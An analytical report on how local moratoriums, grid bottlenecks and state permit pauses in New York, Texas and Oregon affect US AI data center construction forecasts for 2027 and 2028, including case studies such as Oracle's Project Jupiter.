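
Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. That capacity is about 72 gigawatts, calculated by subtraction from Rystad's other figures, so a little under 24 gigawatts would slip. Moratoriums and state pauses account for only about 1 gigawatt, unless Texas renews its pause.

The grid is the main bottleneck. Connecting to it takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. SemiAnalysis estimates that the country adds barely 15 gigawatts a year of generation that grid operators can count on at peak demand, and factories and other new users need some of that. If the firm is right that developers will add 38 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, a large share of them must supply their own power or agree to cut their use when the grid is short.

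Developers who want to generate power on site also have to wait for equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that buyers who ordered jet-engine turbines in 2025 can expect them between 2028 and 2030. By mid-2026, developers had planned 189 gigawatts of gas generation at data centers, about twice the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Much of that capacity will never be built, and Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, which compiled the total, said it was "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals were serious.

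Electrical equipment accounts for less than a tenth of a data center's cost, but the building can't open without it. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one component of large transformers, and several major manufacturers already have orders for the next three to four years. Hyperscalers avoid much of the wait by paying deposits and ordering before construction begins, which new developers often can't do. Almost half of the US pipeline belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column by Chris Bryant quoted in The Week.

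Sites are also short of electricians and pipe fitters. Core Scientific, which was building a campus for the cloud company CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, blamed delays there on permits, the weather, and a chip redesign that changed the building.

These shortages help explain the audit's low count, because the audit attributes a delay to a moratorium only if nothing else would have held the project up just as long.

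### Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in southern New Mexico, for OpenAI. The local government supported the project, and Doña Ana County's commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for it on September 19, 2025, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). The New Mexico Environmental Law Center sued, alleging that the meeting had violated the state's open meetings law. No local moratorium was involved, and opponents had to target the project's power supply instead.

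Jupiter was to run on its own gas plants rather than the grid. Earlier in 2025, state legislators had amended an energy bill at a late stage to allow private "microgrids" of 20 megawatts or more and exempt them from state regulation unless they sold power to a public utility. Guzman (2026), in *How a law to allow microgrids made way*, reports that a lobbyist for one of Jupiter's developers had argued for the idea in committee, and that one of the bill's sponsors later felt "hoodwinked". Under the law, the campus did not have to wait for a utility, but it still needed an air permit for the plants and a pipeline to supply them with gas.

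The developers applied for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold at which a plant is treated as a major source of pollution. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that state regulators thought one could emit 521 tons and the other 388. In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plan to change the application. In April Oracle withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells made by Bloom Energy.

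Fuel cells emit less but still need gas. The proposed pipeline is about 17 miles long, and 0.63 miles of it would cross state trust land. On March 20, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to allow the crossing (KANW, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026). She refused again in July, calling the burden on the state's water and other resources "extreme" (Bowling, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026). The pipeline company told federal regulators that no other viable route existed.

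The Bureau of Land Management approved 16 miles of the pipeline's route after cutting a year-long environmental review to 14 days, according to KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026). But staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which must also approve the pipeline, objected that the application lacked a review by the state's historic preservation office. The company missed the deadline to submit that review, and on May 15 the commission began a full review of its own. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029.

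The companies still give earlier dates. KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that the pipeline's owner moved its expected opening from August 2026 to February 2027, and that Oracle said Project Jupiter "remains on schedule". But by late September Oracle had issued a force majeure notice (a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from an obligation) to protect itself financially if the project was late or canceled. Public assurances like Oracle's, including those it gave about Shackelford County, are weak evidence that a data center is on time.

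Opponents had a setback in September, when the state's supreme court unanimously lifted a stay on the air permit (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). In October, Oracle changed the fuel cell design again to cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent, and regulators needed more time to review it. On November 3, the regulators and the developers asked to cancel a hearing due to begin on December 7 (KRWG, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). The developers also gave up their right to a decision by November 23 rather than risk a refusal (Ashraf, *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*).

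The finished buildings have no power. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has said she will pause large data center development on her first day in office, so a moratorium may still affect Jupiter, more than a year after the project's problems began.

It is debatable how much of the delay the opposition caused. The developers designed the gas plants too close to the emissions limit and changed the power plant twice, and the pipeline company filed an incomplete application. Colin Cox, a lawyer for an environmental group that opposes the project, called the latest postponement "a problem of their own making". But the public comments helped bring about the hearing, and an elected official blocked the only workable route by refusing to provide a strip of land less than a mile long.

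The latest design would draw 1.6 gigawatts from the fuel cells, about as much as the 1.5 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis found all local moratoriums nationwide were likely to delay. Generating power on site can give state and federal officials authority over a project, and they answer to a much larger public than county officials do.

### What a steady forecast can prove

A forecast can hold steady because no projects were delayed, because the forecaster had already allowed for delays, or because new projects replaced the delayed ones. SemiAnalysis has reported delays at Jupiter, Nebius and Core Scientific, which rules out the first explanation.

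SemiAnalysis's forecast total has stayed steady in large part because it already allows for delays. The firm uses its own construction times instead of developers' dates, so a site that opens a year after its announced date may still be on time in the firm's model. This is good forecasting, but it makes a steady total weak evidence that few projects ran late.

New projects replacing delayed or canceled ones probably explain some of the rest. In August, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) endorsed Elon Musk's plan for SpaceX to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and possibly more than 10. By November SpaceX's target was 13 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis had found more than 9 across its sites, 3.6 of them under construction. SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast barely moved, so if several of those gigawatts were new to it, a similar amount must have dropped out or moved to a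 later year. SemiAnalysis may also have already expected most of SpaceX's growth. It publishes its revisions as net changes, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Capacity under construction in the main US markets fell in the second half of 2025, for the first time since 2020, according to CBRE, a real estate firm cited in The Register's *NIMBY pushback begins to bite US datacenter buildout*. CBRE links the fall partly to community opposition. Its figure excludes newer markets, where many of the largest campuses are going up, so the national total could still have been rising.

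A company that sells transformers can supply a replacement project as easily as the original, but replacement doesn't show that opposition had no effect, because the total might have risen without the losses. Money for more construction was available. Estimates of the largest technology companies' 2026 spending went from about $600 billion in March (Kandek, *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*, 2026) to $770 billion in June (New Kerala, *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending*, 2026), though the two may cover different companies. A flat forecast in a year of rising budgets could mean that something was holding construction back. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks chip manufacturing is the long-run limit. If he is right, losing a few sites may make little difference, because there would be no chips to put in them.

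The 1 and 5 percent revisions cover the six months to June 2026 and concern capacity due by that December. Most of those buildings were already under construction, and the surge in moratoriums had only begun. The revisions are therefore useful evidence against Sightline's headline number but provide almost no evidence about the effect of moratoriums. The twelve-month claim about 2027 is more relevant, but much of that capacity was also safe before the surge. A 2028 forecast that stayed level through another year of local restrictions would be much stronger evidence, since developers have yet to start building most of that capacity.

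A steady forecast may also be wrong. In June, half a year before anyone could check, SemiAnalysis cited as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026, which matched CoreWeave's own guidance. SemiAnalysis's estimate of new US capacity in 2026 was about 20 gigawatts in March, according to Kandek. SynMax quoted it as 21 in the summer, and by September it was under 19. Rounding could explain much of that change, but a real drop of 1 or 2 gigawatts would be about as large as everything the audit attributes to moratoriums.

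Counts of the capacity that has opened are harder to find than forecasts. Jefferies put the worldwide total for 2025 at 8.9 gigawatts, well above Sightline's figure of nearly 6, which leaves out smaller sites. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI sites around the world by satellite and estimates that their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. This is strong evidence that construction is accelerating. But those sites added an average of only about 7.5 gigawatts a year. For SemiAnalysis' 2026 forecast to be right, the United States alone would have to add more than twice that amount this year.

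## The statewide pauses in New York and Texas

A developer can get around a local moratorium by moving to the next town or choosing land with the right zoning, but neither helps when a state stops issuing environmental permits. This may be why the researchers behind the audit said they would worry about a strict statewide pause that covered even projects with their own power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros gave Texas as an example, according to Tom's Hardware.

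The pauses that the governors of New York, Texas and Oregon ordered in the summer and fall of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of that worry, though an imperfect one. New York's pause may last a year or more, but SemiAnalysis found little planned capacity there. Texas has far more, but it stopped issuing permits for only eight weeks.

| Order | Start in 2026 | What it stops | What can continue | End |
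|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York permits | July 14 | Discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Projects that need only local permits or had complete state applications | When the state finishes a study |
| Texas grid | August 3 | ERCOT's first group study of large power users, and approvals to energize data centers of 75 MW or more | Projects that don't need the grid | No public sign of an end by November 28 |
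| Oregon state land | September 8 | Leases, sales and rights-of-way on state property | Projects on private land | July 1, 2027 |
| Texas permits | September 21 | Air, stormwater and other state environmental permits | Construction under existing permits | November 16, 2026 |
| Oregon permits | October 9 | Air and water pollution permits | Construction under existing permits | July 1, 2027 |

### New York's order and the bill it replaced

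New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, in the last hours of its session. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would have paused state permits for new data centers with peak demand of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Under an earlier version, the pause would have lasted three years. The act also required a report on data centers' environmental effects, due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a New York policy research center. The moratorium would therefore have ended at least six months before the state had to publish its findings.

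Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14 instead of signing the bill. The order applies only to data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside their applications for discretionary permits, which officials may refuse on the merits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists exemptions for facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The freeze does not cover applications the department had deemed complete before the order, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*, and it does not affect local permits.

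Hochul describes the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service finishes a study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. In a related proceeding on grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027, but neither step lifts the pause. If the study runs late, the order could stop permits for longer than the bill would have.

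The higher threshold makes little difference to the AI buildout, because the large campuses proposed in New York all exceed 50 megawatts. It mostly helps data centers between 20 and 50 megawatts.

The pause also gives the state bargaining power. In an outline published with the order, New York suggests that developers contribute $1 million to the local community for each megawatt of demand. At that rate, the developer of a 500-megawatt campus would pay $500 million, three times what NorthPoint offered in Hazle Township.

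The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permitting by executive order and whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights under New York law. A successful lawsuit could end the pause early, at least for some projects.

### The 0.8 gigawatts in New York

In May 2026, developers had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers in the New York grid operator's queue, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The audit's 1 gigawatt of exposed capacity is a small part of that total. SemiAnalysis has not publicly named the projects behind the 0.8 gigawatts it expects to be late. One of the audit's three delayed projects is NorthPoint's Pennsylvania campus, so at most two can be in New York.

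The table lists six large proposals. The Rockefeller Institute described five of them in June. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* covers the sixth, which Stream Data Centers wants to build next to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's historic homeland.

| Location | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Massena | 635 MW | Under review by the planning board |
| Genesee County (Stream) | 500 MW | In local development and permitting |
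| Town of Tonawanda | 300 MW | On hold because of the grid operator's backlog |
| Lysander | 300 MW | Under a six-month town moratorium from May 7 |
| Ilion | 200 MW | Developer had applied to a state cleanup program |
| Albany | 180 MW | No city permit applications by early June |

Four pairs of these projects add up to about 0.8 gigawatts, though no single project is close. Stream's campus and either of the 300-megawatt projects total 800 megawatts. Massena totals 815 megawatts with Albany and 835 with Ilion.

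Some of these pairs fit the audit's test poorly. The Tonawanda project was already waiting for the grid operator, so the state's pause may not have caused its delay. The Albany developer had not yet applied to the city, so that project is probably at too early a stage for SemiAnalysis' near-term forecast. Compute Forecast's headline describes Stream's campus as an exception to New York's restrictions, though the article also calls it a test of whether they can influence a project already in local permitting. If the order does not apply to that campus, the most likely pair is Massena and Ilion. The Massena plans include 316 diesel generators, which would almost certainly need a state air permit.

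This is still guesswork, because the list leaves out some older proposals and SemiAnalysis measures IT capacity, while developers often quote the power for a whole site. The six projects total about 2.1 gigawatts, so the firm must have left out at least some of them when it counted 1 gigawatt as exposed.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.8 gigawatts was due in 2027. Suppose a developer had expected its last state permit in October 2026 and needed 15 months to build. The data center would have opened in January 2028. If the pause delays the permit until July 2027, the data center opens nine months late, in October 2028, but the 2027 total doesn't change. If the developer needed only 12 months to build, the data center would have opened in October 2027, and the same delay would reduce the 2027 total.

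### Texas stops approving grid connections

Texas governor Greg Abbott spent 2025 courting data centers and calling the state the "epicenter" of AI development. By the summer of 2026 data centers were unpopular with voters, and a Fox News poll put Abbott only one point ahead of Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor. On August 3 Abbott told ERCOT, the main grid operator, and the Public Utility Commission, which oversees it, to audit the water use, cooling, tax breaks and ownership of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that neither could approve new data center connections until the audit was done.

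ERCOT responded the same day, according to the National Law Review. It paused Batch Zero, its first study of large power users as a group, and stopped approving requests to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

The Batch Zero pause affects projects at an early stage of getting power. ERCOT had planned to tell developers on August 7 whether they qualified and to allocate power among them by spring 2027. A developer who waited for that allocation before building would have had trouble opening in 2027 even without the pause. The freeze on energizing more directly threatens 2026 and 2027 openings, because it can leave a finished building without power.

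According to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit Stops Short of Ban* (2026), Abbott's directive did not make clear whether the audit covered the whole queue or only Batch Zero, or whether a project could proceed once ERCOT had finished reviewing that project's answers.

At least one large campus seems to have kept growing. In September, Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, had been delivered. The research group Epoch AI puts the capacity of those six at 618 megawatts and estimates that the last two came online around November 1, according to Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (2026). Oracle has not confirmed the date. If Epoch is right, about 200 megawatts started up three months into the grid pause, under an earlier approval or with power generated on site.

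### How much capacity is waiting in Texas

By August, ERCOT's queue had grown to more than 1,800 requests totaling over 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centers. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

In September ERCOT sorted the projects into groups, which give a better idea of what the pause could delay. The National Law Review reports the totals, and the averages are calculated from them.

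| Group | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

The three groups total 496.5 gigawatts, more than the August queue, although ERCOT sorted only 735 projects. The two counts must use different dates or definitions. The average project in the top tier is less than half the size of those in the other groups, which suggests that much of the queue's capacity comes from very large campuses that are less certain to be built.

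The top tier alone has 29 times the capacity that SemiAnalysis found delayed nationwide, and more than three times the capacity exposed to local moratoriums. But developers would build it over several years. Before the sorting, ERCOT officials had estimated that about 65 gigawatts of Batch Zero was the most likely to be built by 2032, or roughly 11 gigawatts a year.

At that rate, delaying the whole tier by four months would leave Texas with about 3.7 gigawatts less capacity at any given time than without the delay. That is more than the audit's 2.3 gigawatts. The actual effect is probably smaller, because many of these projects were not ready to connect in the fall of 2026 and ERCOT's placements were conditional.

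### The freeze on environmental permits

The August order left developers the option of generating their own power. On September 21, Abbott made that much harder by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centers. "Until they do, TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects," he wrote, referring to the audits by ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

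TCEQ issues the air permits that gas-fired power plants need and the stormwater permits that cover construction sites. The law firm Bracewell advised that the freeze applied whether or not a project was in ERCOT's queue, according to Tom's Hardware. As written, the freeze was the strict state pause that Barkin and colleagues had feared but left out of their total. In November they called a prolonged freeze at TCEQ the biggest risk to their forecast. They said they had told paying subscribers which companies were most exposed, but did not name the companies in the article.

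In October Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and FracTracker Alliance, which tracks energy projects, noticed that TCEQ was still approving some construction permits for data centers despite the freeze. The agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff could review them, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story republished by La Nación. The automated system had apparently kept granting permits after the governor told the agency to stop.

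The two groups also reported that within days of Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied, "No permits have been approved." Both statements can be true, since a preliminary approval is not a permit. If the agency's staff kept working on applications during the freeze, a developer might lose less than the full eight weeks.

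Developers with permits could keep building. In October Crusoe started a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft in Abilene, according to satellite tracking in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Both Texas pauses were in force that month, so Crusoe presumably got its permits before September 21.

### Permits restart, and SpaceX gets the first one

Abbott lost the election to Hinojosa on November 3. On Friday, November 13, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on data centers' effects on communities, and by Monday TCEQ was issuing permits again.

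Abbott's September letter had required ERCOT and the water board to complete their audits, which involve more than collecting survey answers. ERCOT's findings were not due until December 10. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits without sharing the results with communities or explaining how it would use them.

SpaceX seems to have received the first permit, for the $24 billion data center near Starbase that had already avoided Brownsville's moratorium. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, citing Politico, says it was an air pollution permit. The freeze could have delayed that permit by eight weeks at most, and by less if TCEQ wasn't ready to issue it in September.

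A widely shared story said that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 data center projects. The National Law Review calls this "only half right", because the figure is the number of requests in the grid queue, and as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. The restart of permitting therefore mainly helps developers who plan to generate their own power, such as SpaceX. A developer who depends on the ERCOT grid can now get a stormwater permit and start clearing land, but may not get the power to run its computers.

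### The December reports and the next governor

ERCOT's audit was largely a survey of more than 250 questions sent to more than 400 projects, as Weber reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). By November 5, 93 percent of 465 projects had answered. On December 3 the share was 95 percent, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott had said that officials must refuse to connect any project that failed to comply. If they follow that literally and the total is still 465, they could refuse to connect about 23 projects.

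The public may learn little about individual projects. ERCOT asked developers for permission to publish their projects' energy and water use, noise levels and locations, but by December 3 the developers of only six projects had said they were open to it. ERCOT then offered to publish each project's county instead of its coordinates. It plans to release the answers in January for projects whose developers agree.

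ERCOT is due to file two reports by December 10, one verifying which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and the other covering effects on communities. The Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them on December 17, the next obvious opportunity to end the grid pause. The commission is also taking comments until December 14 on a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities, a requirement that would continue after the pause ends.

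Officials said in August that the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

Even if the commission reopens the grid in December, it may not stay open for long. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. In August she dismissed Abbott's pause because it "could be for one day". The regular legislative session runs from January 12 to May 31, so a moratorium would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, and seven months or more if Hinojosa waited for new laws to take effect in late summer.

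Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that an unbroken freeze from September through the session would last about eight months. Abbott restarted permits in November, which gave developers about nine weeks to get them before Hinojosa takes over. Permits issued in those weeks will probably remain valid, so Hinojosa's moratorium can delay less if TCEQ issues more of them by January 19.

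### Pennsylvania and Oregon

Tom's Hardware lists Pennsylvania and Oregon with New York and Texas as states that acted that summer, but Pennsylvania did not impose a pause. Its measure requires local consent for state permits and makes developers pay for their own energy infrastructure and meet binding environmental standards, according to McGuireWoods. A developer who meets those conditions can go ahead at any time. As of June, a separate bill for a three-year moratorium on data centers of 25 megawatts or more had only been introduced.

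Oregon imposed a pause in two steps. On September 8 Governor Tina Kotek stopped deals for data centers on state land but said the state lacked the authority for a statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). Developers could easily avoid that order by using private land, as the developers of a Salem project had already proposed after Kotek blocked it on state land in March. On October 9 she told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most of the largest data centers can't be built without those permits, so the order comes close to the moratorium she had said she could not impose, as KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) explains. Amazon, which has more than a dozen large data centers in eastern Oregon, said the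 state could lose billions of dollars in planned investment. The state-land order also held up 20 permit applications for fiber-optic cables, according to D'Attaray's *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (2026).

### Whether the state orders have delayed any 2027 openings

A governor can pause projects that no township can, including a campus on industrial land with its own gas plant. A developer's main remaining protection is already having its permits. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is under construction, so it should be safe from a new freeze on environmental permits. It is less safe from a freeze on energizing, because energizing happens at the end of a project.

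These orders are also easy to reverse. Hochul and Abbott both acted without their legislatures. Abbott's office restarted permitting with a notice to one agency, less than two weeks after the election and before the audit was finished. But developers can't count on a pause ending early, because the next governor can impose another one just as quickly.

By early December, no developer seems to have publicly moved a 2027 opening date because of a governor's order. This is weak evidence that the orders have caused no such delays, since companies are slow to admit delays, as Oracle was with Project Jupiter. SemiAnalysis expects delays in New York but has not said when the affected projects were due to open.

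National construction figures don't show a clear effect either. Cleanview found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts from July through September, down 28 percent from the record 11.7 gigawatts of the previous quarter. New York's order and the Texas grid pause both began in that period, so they could have contributed. But in October, with the Texas permit freeze also in force, starts recovered to 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest month on record. Three large buildings made up more than a third of October's total, so one month is weak evidence. Still, if the state pauses had a severe effect, October's starts should have been lower.

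An eight-week freeze can delay a project's opening from 2027 to 2028 only if the developer needed a permit during those weeks and had planned to open late in 2027. If a developer had planned to break ground on October 1, 2026, and build for 12 months, the freeze would have delayed the start to mid-November and the opening to November 2027. With a 14-month schedule, the opening would have moved from December 2027 to January 2028.

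A second Texas freeze would slow the 2027 buildout much more. A developer without a permit by January 19 would have to wait until June, then finish construction in seven months to open that year.

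## Projects moved or never proposed

If a developer rules out a county before filing an application, analysts have nothing to compare with a moratorium, so neither the audit nor the tallies of blocked projects can include that loss. The available evidence comes from reporters who visited the affected areas, developers' usual practices and companies' statements to investors.

Archie Hall of The Economist called moratoriums "much more bark than bite" for now, after a trip that included Michigan and Ohio. Tom's Hardware reports that he saw a bigger risk in new projects being deterred, and guessed that this would affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. The guess is reasonable, but a visitor to Ohio can't easily find the developers who went to Louisiana instead.

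The Economist reported in June that developers canceled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback. The projects totaled 3.5 gigawatts and were worth $42 billion, according to the article as republished by Hindustan Times, *America’s data-centre backlash puts the AI boom at risk*. That is more capacity than the 2.3 gigawatts the audit found delayed. But developers may build some of the canceled capacity elsewhere. If they built half of it in other counties, the country would lose 1.75 gigawatts. Nobody has published the actual share that was moved.

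Some developers stay despite local opposition. Local officials in Saline, Michigan, voted down an OpenAI project, but it went ahead because the area had no land zoned for industrial use, which broke the state's rule against exclusionary zoning. A developer with such a strong legal argument has a reason to contest a rejection instead of moving.

Defiance, a small city in northwestern Ohio, may have lost a data center that was never proposed. No company had announced one there, according to Kommersant's *Ум за интеллект зашел*. After learning that technology companies had approached the county's economic development agency, residents collected signatures for a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. The council adopted a six-month moratorium in the meantime, and voters approved the ban on November 3, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).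 Without an application, price or opening date, an outsider can't tell whether one of those companies gave up a large campus or they were all making routine inquiries to dozens of counties.

### How developers avoid a local fight

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe moving projects as normal business for large developers. A developer may withdraw before a vote, file a changed design, reuse an old industrial site, or choose unincorporated land, where fewer approvals apply. They write that "the site still dies, but it dies quietly, and the project moves somewhere else." SemiAnalysis follows enough filings to know the pattern well, but it doesn't say how many projects moved or how much time they lost.

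Building on unincorporated land helps a developer avoid a city's moratorium but not a county's. *How data centres became one of America's hottest political issues*, a September article from The Economist carried by Hindustan Times, reported that in more than half a dozen states, over a fifth of counties had passed at least one moratorium. It also reported that American counties considered 409 moratoriums or similar measures in the first eight months of 2026, nearly seven times the number in all of 2025.

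Large companies protect themselves by "land banking", or holding several possible sites at once. Suppose each site has a 20 percent chance of being under a moratorium when the developer needs it. If a developer holds three sites in counties that decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 percent (0.2 to the third power). Even if the risk at each site rose to 50 percent, the chance of losing all three would be 12.5 percent.

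Holding options on several sites protects a developer only if the sites fail independently. Neighboring counties often copy one another's moratoriums, and a governor's order can close every site in a state on the same day. A small developer who can afford only one land option has no such protection. Moratoriums may therefore shift business toward the largest companies without much changing how much is built nationally.

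Companies can also pay communities to accept a project instead of moving it. *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have promised host communities more money and less secrecy. A University of Virginia poll found that most people would accept a few thousand dollars to support a local data center, with a median of $10,000. The Economist estimates that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, at the $12 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier for a data center without its computers. If payments on that scale won people over, few large projects would need to move. But people answering a poll haven't seen the plan for an actual site, and some residents of Hazle Township called a similar offer a bribe.

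### Where the projects go

Data center construction has been moving toward Republican-leaning states for several years. In late 2022, developers were building most data centers in Democratic-leaning states. By 2025, 68 percent of data centers online were in Republican-leaning states, as are 75 percent of those now under construction and 80 percent of those in planning, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections*, which cites Cleanview.

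Moratoriums can't explain most of this shift. According to Davis and Olson's chart of Bommarito's data, few places adopted one before 2026. Much of the shift had already happened by then. Chris Millay, an analyst at the consultancy Greenmantle, attributes the shift to open land, lighter environmental regulation and a longer history of accepting large industrial projects. Moratoriums may have contributed to the recent rise from 75 to 80 percent, but that rise is small, and many of the new moratoriums are in Republican-leaning states.

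People on opposite sides of the debate predict that restrictions will move projects to other states. The AI Now Institute, which supports moratoriums, warns in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may turn to neighboring states with weaker protections, and argues for federal action on that basis. When Illinois paused applications for its data center tax credits in June, a group of union leaders said the decision would send billions of dollars to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio. Jack Painter of the strategy firm Capstone told The Economist that enough data centers would find a willing community. Their agreement is some evidence, but the prediction supports the arguments of both the institute and the unions, and none of the three names a project that moved.

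Ohio's experience suggests that a state may not welcome data centers for long. Five months after the union leaders named it as a likely winner, its voters had decided 21 local ballot measures on data centers and elected a governor who wants a conditional moratorium. The Insider's *В 10 штатах США на промежуточных выборах будут решать, ограничивать ли строительство* reported that one measure, a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts in Sunbury, would determine the fate of a $2 billion Amazon project. The ban passed easily. Amazon had declined to say whether the votes would affect its construction plans. If Amazon builds the same capacity elsewhere, Sunbury will be one of the few well-documented cases of relocation.

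A developer that moves can also lose its place in line for power. The founder of the research firm Persistence Analytics Group told The Insider that a company may find land and political support in another state and still wait years for electricity. For example, a developer might have a promise of grid power in 2028 at a site where the county adopts a ban, then move to a county that supports the project but where the utility can't deliver power until 2031. A list of projects would show one campus both before and after the move, but the country would be without that capacity for three years.

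A researcher could estimate how many projects moved and how many were never proposed by comparing applications in three groups of counties. Suppose counties with moratoriums received 12 data center applications a year before the pauses and 5 a year after they ended, while their neighbors went from 12 to 17 and similar counties farther away stayed at 12. That would suggest that about 5 projects a year moved to neighboring counties and about 2 were never proposed. The count has to start after the pauses end, because applications fall during a freeze whether or not it deters anyone. Most of the 2026 moratoriums are too recent to study this way.

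### What companies have told investors

Companies now regularly discuss local opposition with investors, but few have said that it changed a particular site or plan. In the clearest case from the fall of 2026, which did not involve a moratorium, Amazon agreed in October never to build data centers on a campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, that it had bought for $427 million, reports Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), citing The Washington Post.

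| Date in 2026 | Company | Statement or decision | Change to construction plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Amazon | Gave up data centers on the Loudoun campus | Yes |
| October | Anthropic | Told investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction it needs | None announced |
| Before the election | Holtec | Paused its stock market listing, mainly citing uncertainty about data centers | None announced |
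| November 4 | OpenAI | Leaders discussed lowering expectations for 2027 capacity | None announced |
| November 5 | Core Scientific | Expected the elections to have no effect on delivery dates | No |
| November | Microsoft | Chose not to extend a contract for computing capacity in Texas | Yes, though the role of opposition is unclear |

*The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's warning appears in the securities filing for its planned stock market listing. Such filings list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought moratoriums a serious enough risk to mention, but not that the company has avoided a site. The OpenAI discussion would be better evidence if it led to a lower target, but the article's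 only source for it is one unnamed person.

Core Scientific's reassurance is weak evidence in the other direction. The company told investors that strong community relationships and regulatory compliance supported its confidence, according to Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. But it had already built five campuses for CoreWeave and was testing the last 100 megawatts. An election poses little risk to projects that far along, and their delivery dates are almost no help in predicting where the company will look for land next.

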